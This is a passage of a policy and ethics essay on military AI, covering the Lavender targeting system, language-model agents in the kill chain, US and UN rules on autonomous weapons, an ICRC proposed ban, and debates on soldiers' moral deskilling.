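In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. According to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Although officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man.

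The army denied using AI to identify militants. In a statement published by the Guardian, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition.

The army and the officers disagree about what Lavender is, but both could be accurate about the checks, since the army described its rules and the officers described their own practice. Unnamed officers may exaggerate, and an army under criticism has reasons to describe its rules instead of what its staff did. It is also unclear how much Lavender contributed to civilian deaths in Gaza. Shany and Shereshevsky list other possible causes, including anger, loose legal interpretations and militants' presence among civilians.

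If the officers' account is right, they had the formal power to decline but could not see the target or take time to think. An officer who checks only that the target is a man learns nothing about what the man is doing or who is with him, and so has no room for mercy and very little for doubt.

Even with this many names, the army could have spent longer on each one. Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,170 hours, which fifty officers working eight hours a day could finish in 16 days. They would catch more errors, though they would still be looking at files rather than people.

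### Agents that interpret before anyone approves

More time would help less if a machine had already done most of the judging. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) argues that this happens when armies use language-model agents to combine intelligence and manage a battle. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. She argues that during these steps, agents take over from people in deciding what to investigate and what the findings mean.

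Programmers of older systems had to specify in advance what should trigger an alert, such as something crossing a perimeter, but an agent can take a goal in ordinary language. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says that one of several trucks may hold a hostage. The agent searches all the sensor data, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and identifies the most likely truck. If the data are poor, it can direct another sensor to the scene without human input. It can also reconcile conflicting sources, such as drone footage of four vehicles and a patrol's report of a small convoy.

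By the time a recommendation reaches an officer, the agent has chosen which evidence to gather and which to rely on. Davidovic concludes that human judgment has little effect on those choices, even if a person approves the strike at the end. She thinks armies cannot justifiably use such agents in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, but considers a ban unrealistic.

Her argument is partly a forecast. She found no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management software made by the defence company Anduril, uses a language-model agent. But she quotes the US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, in which the department promises to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

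Commanders have always relied on other people's interpretations, and Shany and Shereshevsky warn that commanders may trust intelligence officers too much. But each of those officers can also object. Suppose five people handle a target in turn, and each independently stops 1 percent of the attacks that reach them. Together they stop about 4.9 percent. If an agent replaces four of them, the remaining approver stops 1 percent.

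Agents could also remove the details that prompt mercy. Software that combines intelligence keeps what helps to identify a target and filters out the rest. A summary of Orwell's runner might describe him as an enemy soldier, probably a courier, and leave out the trousers. An army could reduce this by showing the approver live video along with the agent's conclusion, so Davidovic's argument is most convincing where the approver sees only a summary.

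### The US directive

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the directive does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can therefore exercise this judgment by setting limits before launch, without anyone seeing the person the weapon attacks or being able to spare him.

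The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump told the military to speed up its use of AI (Weaver, 2026). A memorandum he signed that month gave the government 90 days to update the directive. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report (Tan Jingjing, 2026).

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for over a decade. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), their expert group's draft of December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons comply with international law. Because the stated purpose is legal compliance, a supervisor who checked that every attack was lawful and let them all proceed would satisfy the requirement.

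The draft's detailed measures do not add a power to decline either. Under the draft, states should limit how long a weapon operates, where it operates and how many attacks it makes. They should also make sure that it can be deactivated in time, but they could use a self-destruct mechanism instead, so the draft does not guarantee anyone a veto. States should also reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The phrase "due regard for ethical considerations" comes closest to discretionary restraint, and a generous reader could take it to include mercy. The draft covers only autonomous weapons, so it would not apply to decision-support systems such as Lavender.

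American and Russian diplomats weakened the text further on the last day of the experts' talks in September 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, says they forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. Tan's report adds that the deletions included the provision on ethical considerations.

The key phrase changed too, from human judgement and control to "control and human judgment". The Greek delegate preferred the original order, according to a United Nations transcript, but accepted the new one because his delegation thought it clarified that humans exercise the control. The grammar suggests the opposite, since "human" now describes only the judgment. Human Rights Watch still judged the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls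 for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

On 21 November, states decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that a version shown at about two in the morning had promised to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the promise to negotiate and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both were gone. The decision gives operators no new power, and any state can block a later text that would give them some. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

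### A ban on weapons that target people

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would do more for restraint than any other proposal. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, made the case for such a ban on 3 December. The ICRC had already proposed wording in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ban would cover autonomous weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", and any whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC would also limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. One of its officials stressed to Al-Monitor (2026) that it is not seeking to ban all autonomous weapons.

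The ICRC's reasons mostly concern unlawful harm. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) compares the weapons to anti-personnel mines, which states first restricted and then banned. A sufficiently accurate machine could resolve the worry about unlawful attacks in combat. But the ICRC has also based the proposal on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity", and greater accuracy would not necessarily address those.

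Whatever its purpose, the ban would protect restraint better than the US directive or the UN draft. A human would have to decide on each attack aimed at a person, so no machine could shoot Orwell's runner on its own. Even a supervised weapon whose attacks a human can veto would presumably violate the ban, because it attacks unless someone intervenes.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not protect people inside a military object. A machine programmed to recognise B-17 bombers could have shot down Charlie Brown's crew without breaking the ban, and Stigler would not have been there to let them go. The ban would also not cover decision-support systems, so officers could go on approving a name every 20 seconds. And an army could still punish an officer who refused an order to strike.

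None of these texts secures the power to decline a lawful strike, because none of them deals with orders or punishment. Armies would resist a general right to refuse lawful orders, with some reason, since commanders could not plan an operation without knowing who would take part. They might accept a narrower rule that treats clearance to strike as permission, as in the Reaper case, and requires separate consent from an operator who can see the target. Under it, commanders would agree not to punish an operator for withholding that consent, except perhaps when their own troops are under fire.

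## Moral deskilling in armed forces

An operator who can see the target and is free to withhold her consent must still recognise when to withhold it. Some philosophers and military officers worry that armed forces will lose this ability through lack of practice once machines make most of the decisions. Such a loss of moral judgment is called moral deskilling. If it happens, premise 6, that a human role in the decision preserves restraint, could be true when an army first adopts a machine but false twenty years later.

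### How people acquire practical wisdom

The worry comes from virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from a person's character instead of from rules or results. A virtue, such as honesty or courage, is a settled disposition to act well. Aristotle thought people acquire virtues by practice, becoming just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, gives honesty as an example. A learner begins by telling the truth under the guidance of someone already honest. With practice she comes to value honesty for itself and learns whom to tell the truth to, when, and how much.

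Knowing these things takes what Aristotle called practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what a particular situation morally calls for. Rules cannot replace it, because nobody can list in advance every detail that might matter. According to Vallor, most theories of expertise hold that people develop it by making the same kind of decision many times, learning from their mistakes and successes, and accepting correction from those who already have it.

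She distinguishes moral skill from virtue. For Aristotle, virtuous people must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm character. An officer who sees that a strike would be wrong, but orders it to please a superior, has the skill without the virtue. Virtue still requires the skill, because an officer who means well but cannot tell which strikes are wrong will order some of them.

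### Vallor's argument

Applied to armies, the argument has four steps.

1. Using force well takes moral skill.
2. Soldiers develop that skill by repeatedly deciding when and how to use force.
3. Autonomous weapons and targeting software take over those decisions.
4. Without the practice, soldiers lose the skill or never develop it, and they cannot have military virtues such as honour and compassion without it.

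The third step covers more than weapons. Vallor describes an algorithm from West Point that ranks the members of a terrorist network as targets and tends to place mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. Soldiers might still carry out the raid itself, but she asks what moral skill an officer would need to relay the algorithm's choice, or would gain from doing so.

The word "deskilling" comes from the sociologist Harry Braverman, who wrote in 1974 about factory machines that made skilled workers' knowledge redundant. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2015) accepts that computers later freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work, so she treats whether a particular technology deskills its users as an empirical question. She argues that new technologies could also improve people's moral skills, though she thinks market and cultural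 forces do not currently favour this.

Vallor argues that the loss of moral skill would matter even if machines judged better than the best-trained soldiers. Military virtue helps enemies see each other as honourable professionals, which encourages some restraint. It also helps soldiers live with what they have done, and helps civilians welcome them home. Vallor also thinks moral skill is valuable in itself. People regret the loss of handicrafts even when factories make equally good products, and she considers the loss of moral skill far worse.

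The comparison with handicrafts overlooks the harm that practice can do. A soldier who practises deciding when to kill will sometimes kill the wrong person, whereas a potter only spoils some clay. If machines make fewer such mistakes than soldiers, few people would accept the extra deaths to keep soldiers in practice. A more defensible reason to preserve moral skill is that, however good the machines become, people will still need it to decide whether to send them, what they may attack and when to stop.

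Vallor doubts that a human supervisor would remove the risk. Approving or vetoing a machine's choices takes a narrower set of skills than making them. A supervisor with a fraction of a second for each veto cannot investigate or reflect, and one who watches dozens or hundreds of machines may have less discretion than an air traffic controller. She may also be unqualified, because overruling a decision with good reason takes experience of making similar decisions, and she would have nowhere to get it in an automated army.

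This problem could take years to appear, because the first supervisors would have learned their skills before the machines arrived. Suppose experienced operators decline 2 percent of the lawful attacks a machine proposes, and operators who have only ever worked with the machine decline 0.5 percent. If a fifth of the remaining experienced operators leave each year and newcomers replace them, the overall rate falls by half, to about 1 percent, after five years, even though no individual operator has changed.

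Vallor argues that soldiers have moral skill to lose, even though battle has never given them much time for reflection, because practical wisdom is partly the ability to see the right course quickly, without laborious calculation. She thinks armies already rely on a remarkable amount of it, and that rules of engagement will not prevent disaster if nobody in the chain of command can apply them well.

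She suggests that armies automate only tasks in which people consistently make grave errors, and leave soldiers plenty of other decisions. She is sceptical of instead training the engineers who program the weapons, because they would need practice too, and she doubts that textbooks or simulators can provide it. But she would welcome AI that points out morally important features of a battlefield to soldiers, or gives them feedback on their habits. This feedback could help because a soldier who fires from a distance may never learn whom he hit.

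### Whether war teaches restraint

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, criticises Vallor for treating military virtue as a separate kind of virtue that only war can teach. He quotes her 2015 claim that soldiers cannot acquire virtues "in the classroom, or even in a simulator". If that were true, he argues, most modern soldiers could not form the habits, because they see too little combat. Civilians could not judge what armies do either, which would undermine democratic control. Hovd thinks that military courage is ordinary courage in an unusual setting, so a decent person who supervises autonomous weapons would need to learn new practical skills but not develop a new character.

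His example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot in Vietnam. In 1968 American soldiers massacred between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai and a neighbouring hamlet. Thompson came upon the massacre and landed his helicopter between the troops and fleeing villagers. Vallor regards him as a model of military virtue. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in Georgia, where he was a Boy Scout, was active in his church, and had a family that valued integrity and denounced racism. But one biography cannot show where a man's courage came from, and many of the killers presumably had decent upbringings too. Thompson was also stopping a crime, which is different from sparing a lawful target.

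The examples of Orwell and Scharre's team are better evidence for Hovd's position. Nobody needs experience of battle to see a fellow-creature in a man holding up his trousers, or to know that it is wrong to shoot a small girl. But restraint that comes from doubt can depend on experience. The Reaper pilot who took an armed man for a farmer relied on small details, which he had presumably learned to notice by watching many people through a drone's camera. Automation may therefore threaten soldiers' capacity for doubt more than their capacity for mercy.

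War can also teach bad habits, because soldiers who repeatedly act out of fear or anger become used to doing so. This may be why Warner and colleagues found that combat exposure predicted misconduct so strongly. Combat often lacks the guidance and feedback that practice needs to build good character. Soldiers may therefore learn more about restraint away from the fighting than in it, which weakens Vallor's second step.

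### What training and comrades teach

*The Roots of Restraint in War*, a 2018 study for the ICRC by Terry and McQuinn, provides the fullest evidence on how soldiers learn restraint. For its chapter on state armies, Andrew Bell surveyed 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 members of the Philippine army. Those with more training in international humanitarian law were more likely to accept norms of restraint. A mixture of briefings, classroom discussion, case studies and field exercises worked best.

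Bell also studied how American units behaved in Iraq and Afghanistan, so his evidence covers conduct as well as opinion. Units whose officers had received more intensive training in restraint used less violence against civilians, even after he accounted for the officers' ability as combat leaders. This finding counts against the view that soldiers can learn restraint only by fighting.

Simulations also seem to help, if they are stressful enough. At Australia's Royal Military College, instructors deprived cadets of sleep and food for a week and then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful and unethical acts. Many went along, and were shocked when the instructors later played back anonymised recordings. The cadets said nothing else had taught them as much about the need for a strong moral compass. The exercise gave them a choice under pressure, followed by feedback, which is close to what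 Vallor thinks practical wisdom requires. However, the exercise could not show whether they would behave better in a real war.

Comrades also influence soldiers' restraint. In one experiment, Bell told soldiers that 25, 50 or 75 percent of their peers held a certain view of an operation that would cause heavy civilian casualties. Their peers' opinions moved them towards restraint, but the effect weakened above 50 percent. In another experiment, Australian soldiers had to advise a commander on whether to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area. Some learned that the unit's legal officer considered the attack unlawful, some that most of the unit considered it unethical, and some learned both. This information influenced officers more than other ranks, and the two objections together influenced them most.

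These results suggest another way in which automation could reduce restraint. An operator working alone with targeting software has no comrades whose doubts might sway her. An army that replaced most of a unit with machines would immediately lose the effect of peer opinion, even if the remaining soldiers lost no skill. But comrades can also make things worse. Terry and McQuinn describe how loyalty within a unit leads soldiers to cover up abuses, and how hazing has persisted in the Australian forces despite repeated inquiries.

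The ICRC's previous study, from 2004, recommended teaching soldiers the law instead of moral values, because values shift from one conflict to another. Terry and McQuinn disagree. They found that soldiers are more likely to show lasting restraint if they see abuse as "not who we are" as well as against the rules. This is close to Aristotle's idea of choosing an act for its own sake. A soldier who has made restraint part of his identity might spare even a lawful target, which a soldier who holds back only to avoid punishment has no reason to do. Their study does not test this, because it measures restraint against IHL, so its findings may not extend to discretionary restraint beyond the legal minimum.

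### New powers and old habits

Hovd still thinks deskilling is a danger, but he expects it to come from changes in what armies can do. A person's skills depend partly on the setting. In 1951 and 1964, American professional basketball widened the area near the basket to curb tall stars such as George Mikan and Wilt Chamberlain, which made their skills less useful without changing the players. Similarly, AI could let an army act on a scale that its leaders' moral habits are inadequate for, even if the leaders are as decent as before.

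Hovd's example is the American drone campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, argued that drones were not inherently unlawful and that the United States had used air strikes against enemy leaders since the Second World War. Hovd answers that this comparison leaves out scale. Drones made strikes cheaper and removed the risk to pilots, so the United States could carry out many more, and civilians lived under a constant threat from above. Because no single operator could notice this, Hovd considers military leaders more likely than operators to become morally deskilled.

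This is a real danger, but "deskilling" is an odd name for it. Leaders who face a new problem without the ideas to understand it have not lost a skill. The remedies also differ, since Vallor's argument supports giving soldiers more decisions, whereas Hovd's supports regular reviews of the combined effect of all the strikes. Hovd is also largely untroubled if moral knowledge moves from individuals into technology and institutions, as long as the institution still has it. On that view, an army would lose little by building restraint into its machines, if it could do this well.

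Guha and Galliott are more sceptical. In *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* (Journal of Military Ethics, 2023), they accept that the question is important but argue that deskilling may be the wrong concept for answering it. The comparison with factories is indeed loose. As Hovd explains, Braverman was mainly concerned that workers were losing control of production to their employers, which has little to do with whether a soldier can recognise a reason for mercy.

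Guha and Galliott also object that people who worry about deskilling confuse the "warrior" with the "soldier". A warrior is commonly said to seek personal honour in combat, while a soldier serves an institution and follows its rules. If modern restraint comes mainly from discipline and law, armies could preserve much of it without personal encounters between enemies. But Orwell's restraint did not come from discipline, so the distinction does less to answer the worry about losing mercy. Their third objection is that the debate assumes a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons. This objection is weaker against the claim about decision-support systems, which armies already use.

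### Sparing soldiers from moral injury

Moral injury is the lasting damage people can suffer from doing or seeing something they believe is wrong. *A Taste of Armageddon*, also in the Journal of Military Ethics, examines whether armies should use autonomous weapons to spare soldiers this harm. It treats moral injury as a deterioration of character, which just societies are committed to preventing, and compares it with the opposite risk of moral deskilling. It concludes that using autonomous weapons for this purpose involves problematic trade-offs for military virtue.

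Moral injury complicates Vallor's argument, because the practice that is supposed to build a soldier's character can also damage it. Moral injury is known to harm people serving now, while moral deskilling is a prediction. An army that keeps soldiers in decisions to kill so that they stay morally skilled is asking them to risk moral injury for the benefit of others.

Partial human control could cause both problems at once. An operator who approves a strike every minute might feel responsible for the deaths but have too small a part in the decisions to learn from them. Giving her fewer decisions and more time for each would probably reduce both risks, but would also mean fewer attacks.

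### Staffs that defer to software

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply the worry to commanders and their staffs. Vallor's point is that skill fades without practice. Ringquist and Thompson add that a staff officer who repeatedly accepts a machine's recommendations without reflection makes a habit of deferring to it, even if every recommendation is correct. An army's decisions could therefore improve each year while its officers became worse at making decisions themselves.

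Ringquist and Thompson connect this with akrasia, Aristotle's term for weakness of will. The term fits an officer who knows she ought to check a recommendation but lets it through because she is in a hurry. It fits less well if she sincerely believes the software is better than she is, because then she is acting on her own judgment.

Speed makes it harder for officers to do anything but defer. Ringquist and Thompson report a 2025 goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If twenty officers shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

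The two instructors think it would be imprudent to ignore AI tools that improve military decisions. They want staffs to train both with and without AI, and to learn how to avoid relying on it too much. Armies also have a practical reason to train without AI, since commanders may lose access to their software in a war. But the instructors' argument about deskilling is purely conceptual. They offer no measurements, and they expressly decline to judge whether Israeli leaders who used AI in Gaza lost any moral skill.

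*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, a 2026 article by Güneysu of Anadolu University in Turkey, uses Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of how people come to take part in massacres. Kelman identified three causes: people stop judging for themselves because an authority has approved the killing, the work becomes routine, and they no longer see the victims as individuals. Güneysu expects autonomous weapons to bring about all three. He expects soldiers to trust a successful machine as they trust a seasoned veteran, and to see the people it kills as numbers.

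Biggar, who is sceptical of the deskilling argument, expects soldiers who work with AI to be "differently skilled" rather than deskilled. Güneysu replies that soldiers with different skills can still be less skilled. Guha and Galliott call the argument speculative, and he responds that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian work such as nursing, and that armies will naturally follow. But these studies do not show that moral skill declines in the same way, since a nurse who loses technical skills to a machine may care about her patients as much as ever.

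Güneysu sees early signs of moral deskilling among Israeli soldiers who ridiculed the dead and grieving civilians in Gaza. He concedes that researchers have not yet established how much of this dehumanisation is due to AI. The soldiers who mocked civilians were not necessarily the officers who used targeting software, and he also describes tough rules of engagement and hostile attitudes that existed before the war. To attribute this behaviour to the software, researchers would need to show that units that relied on it behaved worse than similar units that did not.

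### Doctors who worked with AI

Evidence from medicine comes closer to measuring deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The software helped doctors spot growths during camera examinations of the bowel. The clinics used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 examinations.

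In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In a similar period afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking for growths. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) considers this gap important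 and thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably still affected the result. Another study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), covered 4,712 patients at a single centre between 2021 and 2023 and found no decline in unaided detection.

Even if AI caused the Polish drop, lack of practice is a poor explanation. The doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 later examinations without AI, not many fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it.

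*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar result for reading comprehension. In the experiment, 85 people worked with AI and 83 without it, and then everyone did a final set of problems without AI. Those who had used AI solved 76 percent of the final problems, against 89 percent for the others, and they skipped more. One session with AI is unlikely to have damaged their ability to read, so they had probably stopped trying as hard. Both studies fit Ringquist and Thompson's worry about habits of deference better than Vallor's worry about lost practice.

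Moral skill may last longer than a doctor's skill at spotting growths, which is used only at work, because a soldier can also practise patience and compassion with his family and comrades. But an army could lose moral skill without noticing. A laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma, but no test can confirm that a soldier was right to spare someone. The doctors also presumably still wanted to find every growth, while a soldier who stops showing mercy may have stopped caring, in which case training him to recognise when mercy is called for would not help.

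### How to measure moral deskilling

Nobody appears to have measured moral deskilling in soldiers. The ICRC's surveys did not test the effects of AI, and experiments on automation bias measure how people behave when a machine advises them, not what they can still do after years of relying on it.

A staff college could test for moral deskilling by randomly assigning officers to plan operations with or without AI for a year, and examining both groups without AI before and after. The exam scenarios should include people who are certainly lawful targets. Otherwise the AI group might show less restraint only because they had got used to better information and had fewer doubts, which would not be a loss of moral skill. Experienced officers could mark the answers without knowing who had used AI. They would need to score what each officer noticed and their reasons, as well as how often they declined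 to use force.

If the AI group became worse at noticing morally important details and at declining attacks for good reasons, while the other group did not, that would be strong evidence of moral deskilling. Vallor's version predicts that the effect would be largest among recruits who had never worked without AI. To test this, the college would have to follow several years' intakes.

The size of the test depends on how often officers spare the target. If they did so in 10 percent of decisions in one group and 5 percent in the other, the college would need about 430 independent decisions from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, it would need about 4,700 from each group. Armies that adopted Ringquist and Thompson's proposal to train staffs both with and without AI could collect much of this data during that training.
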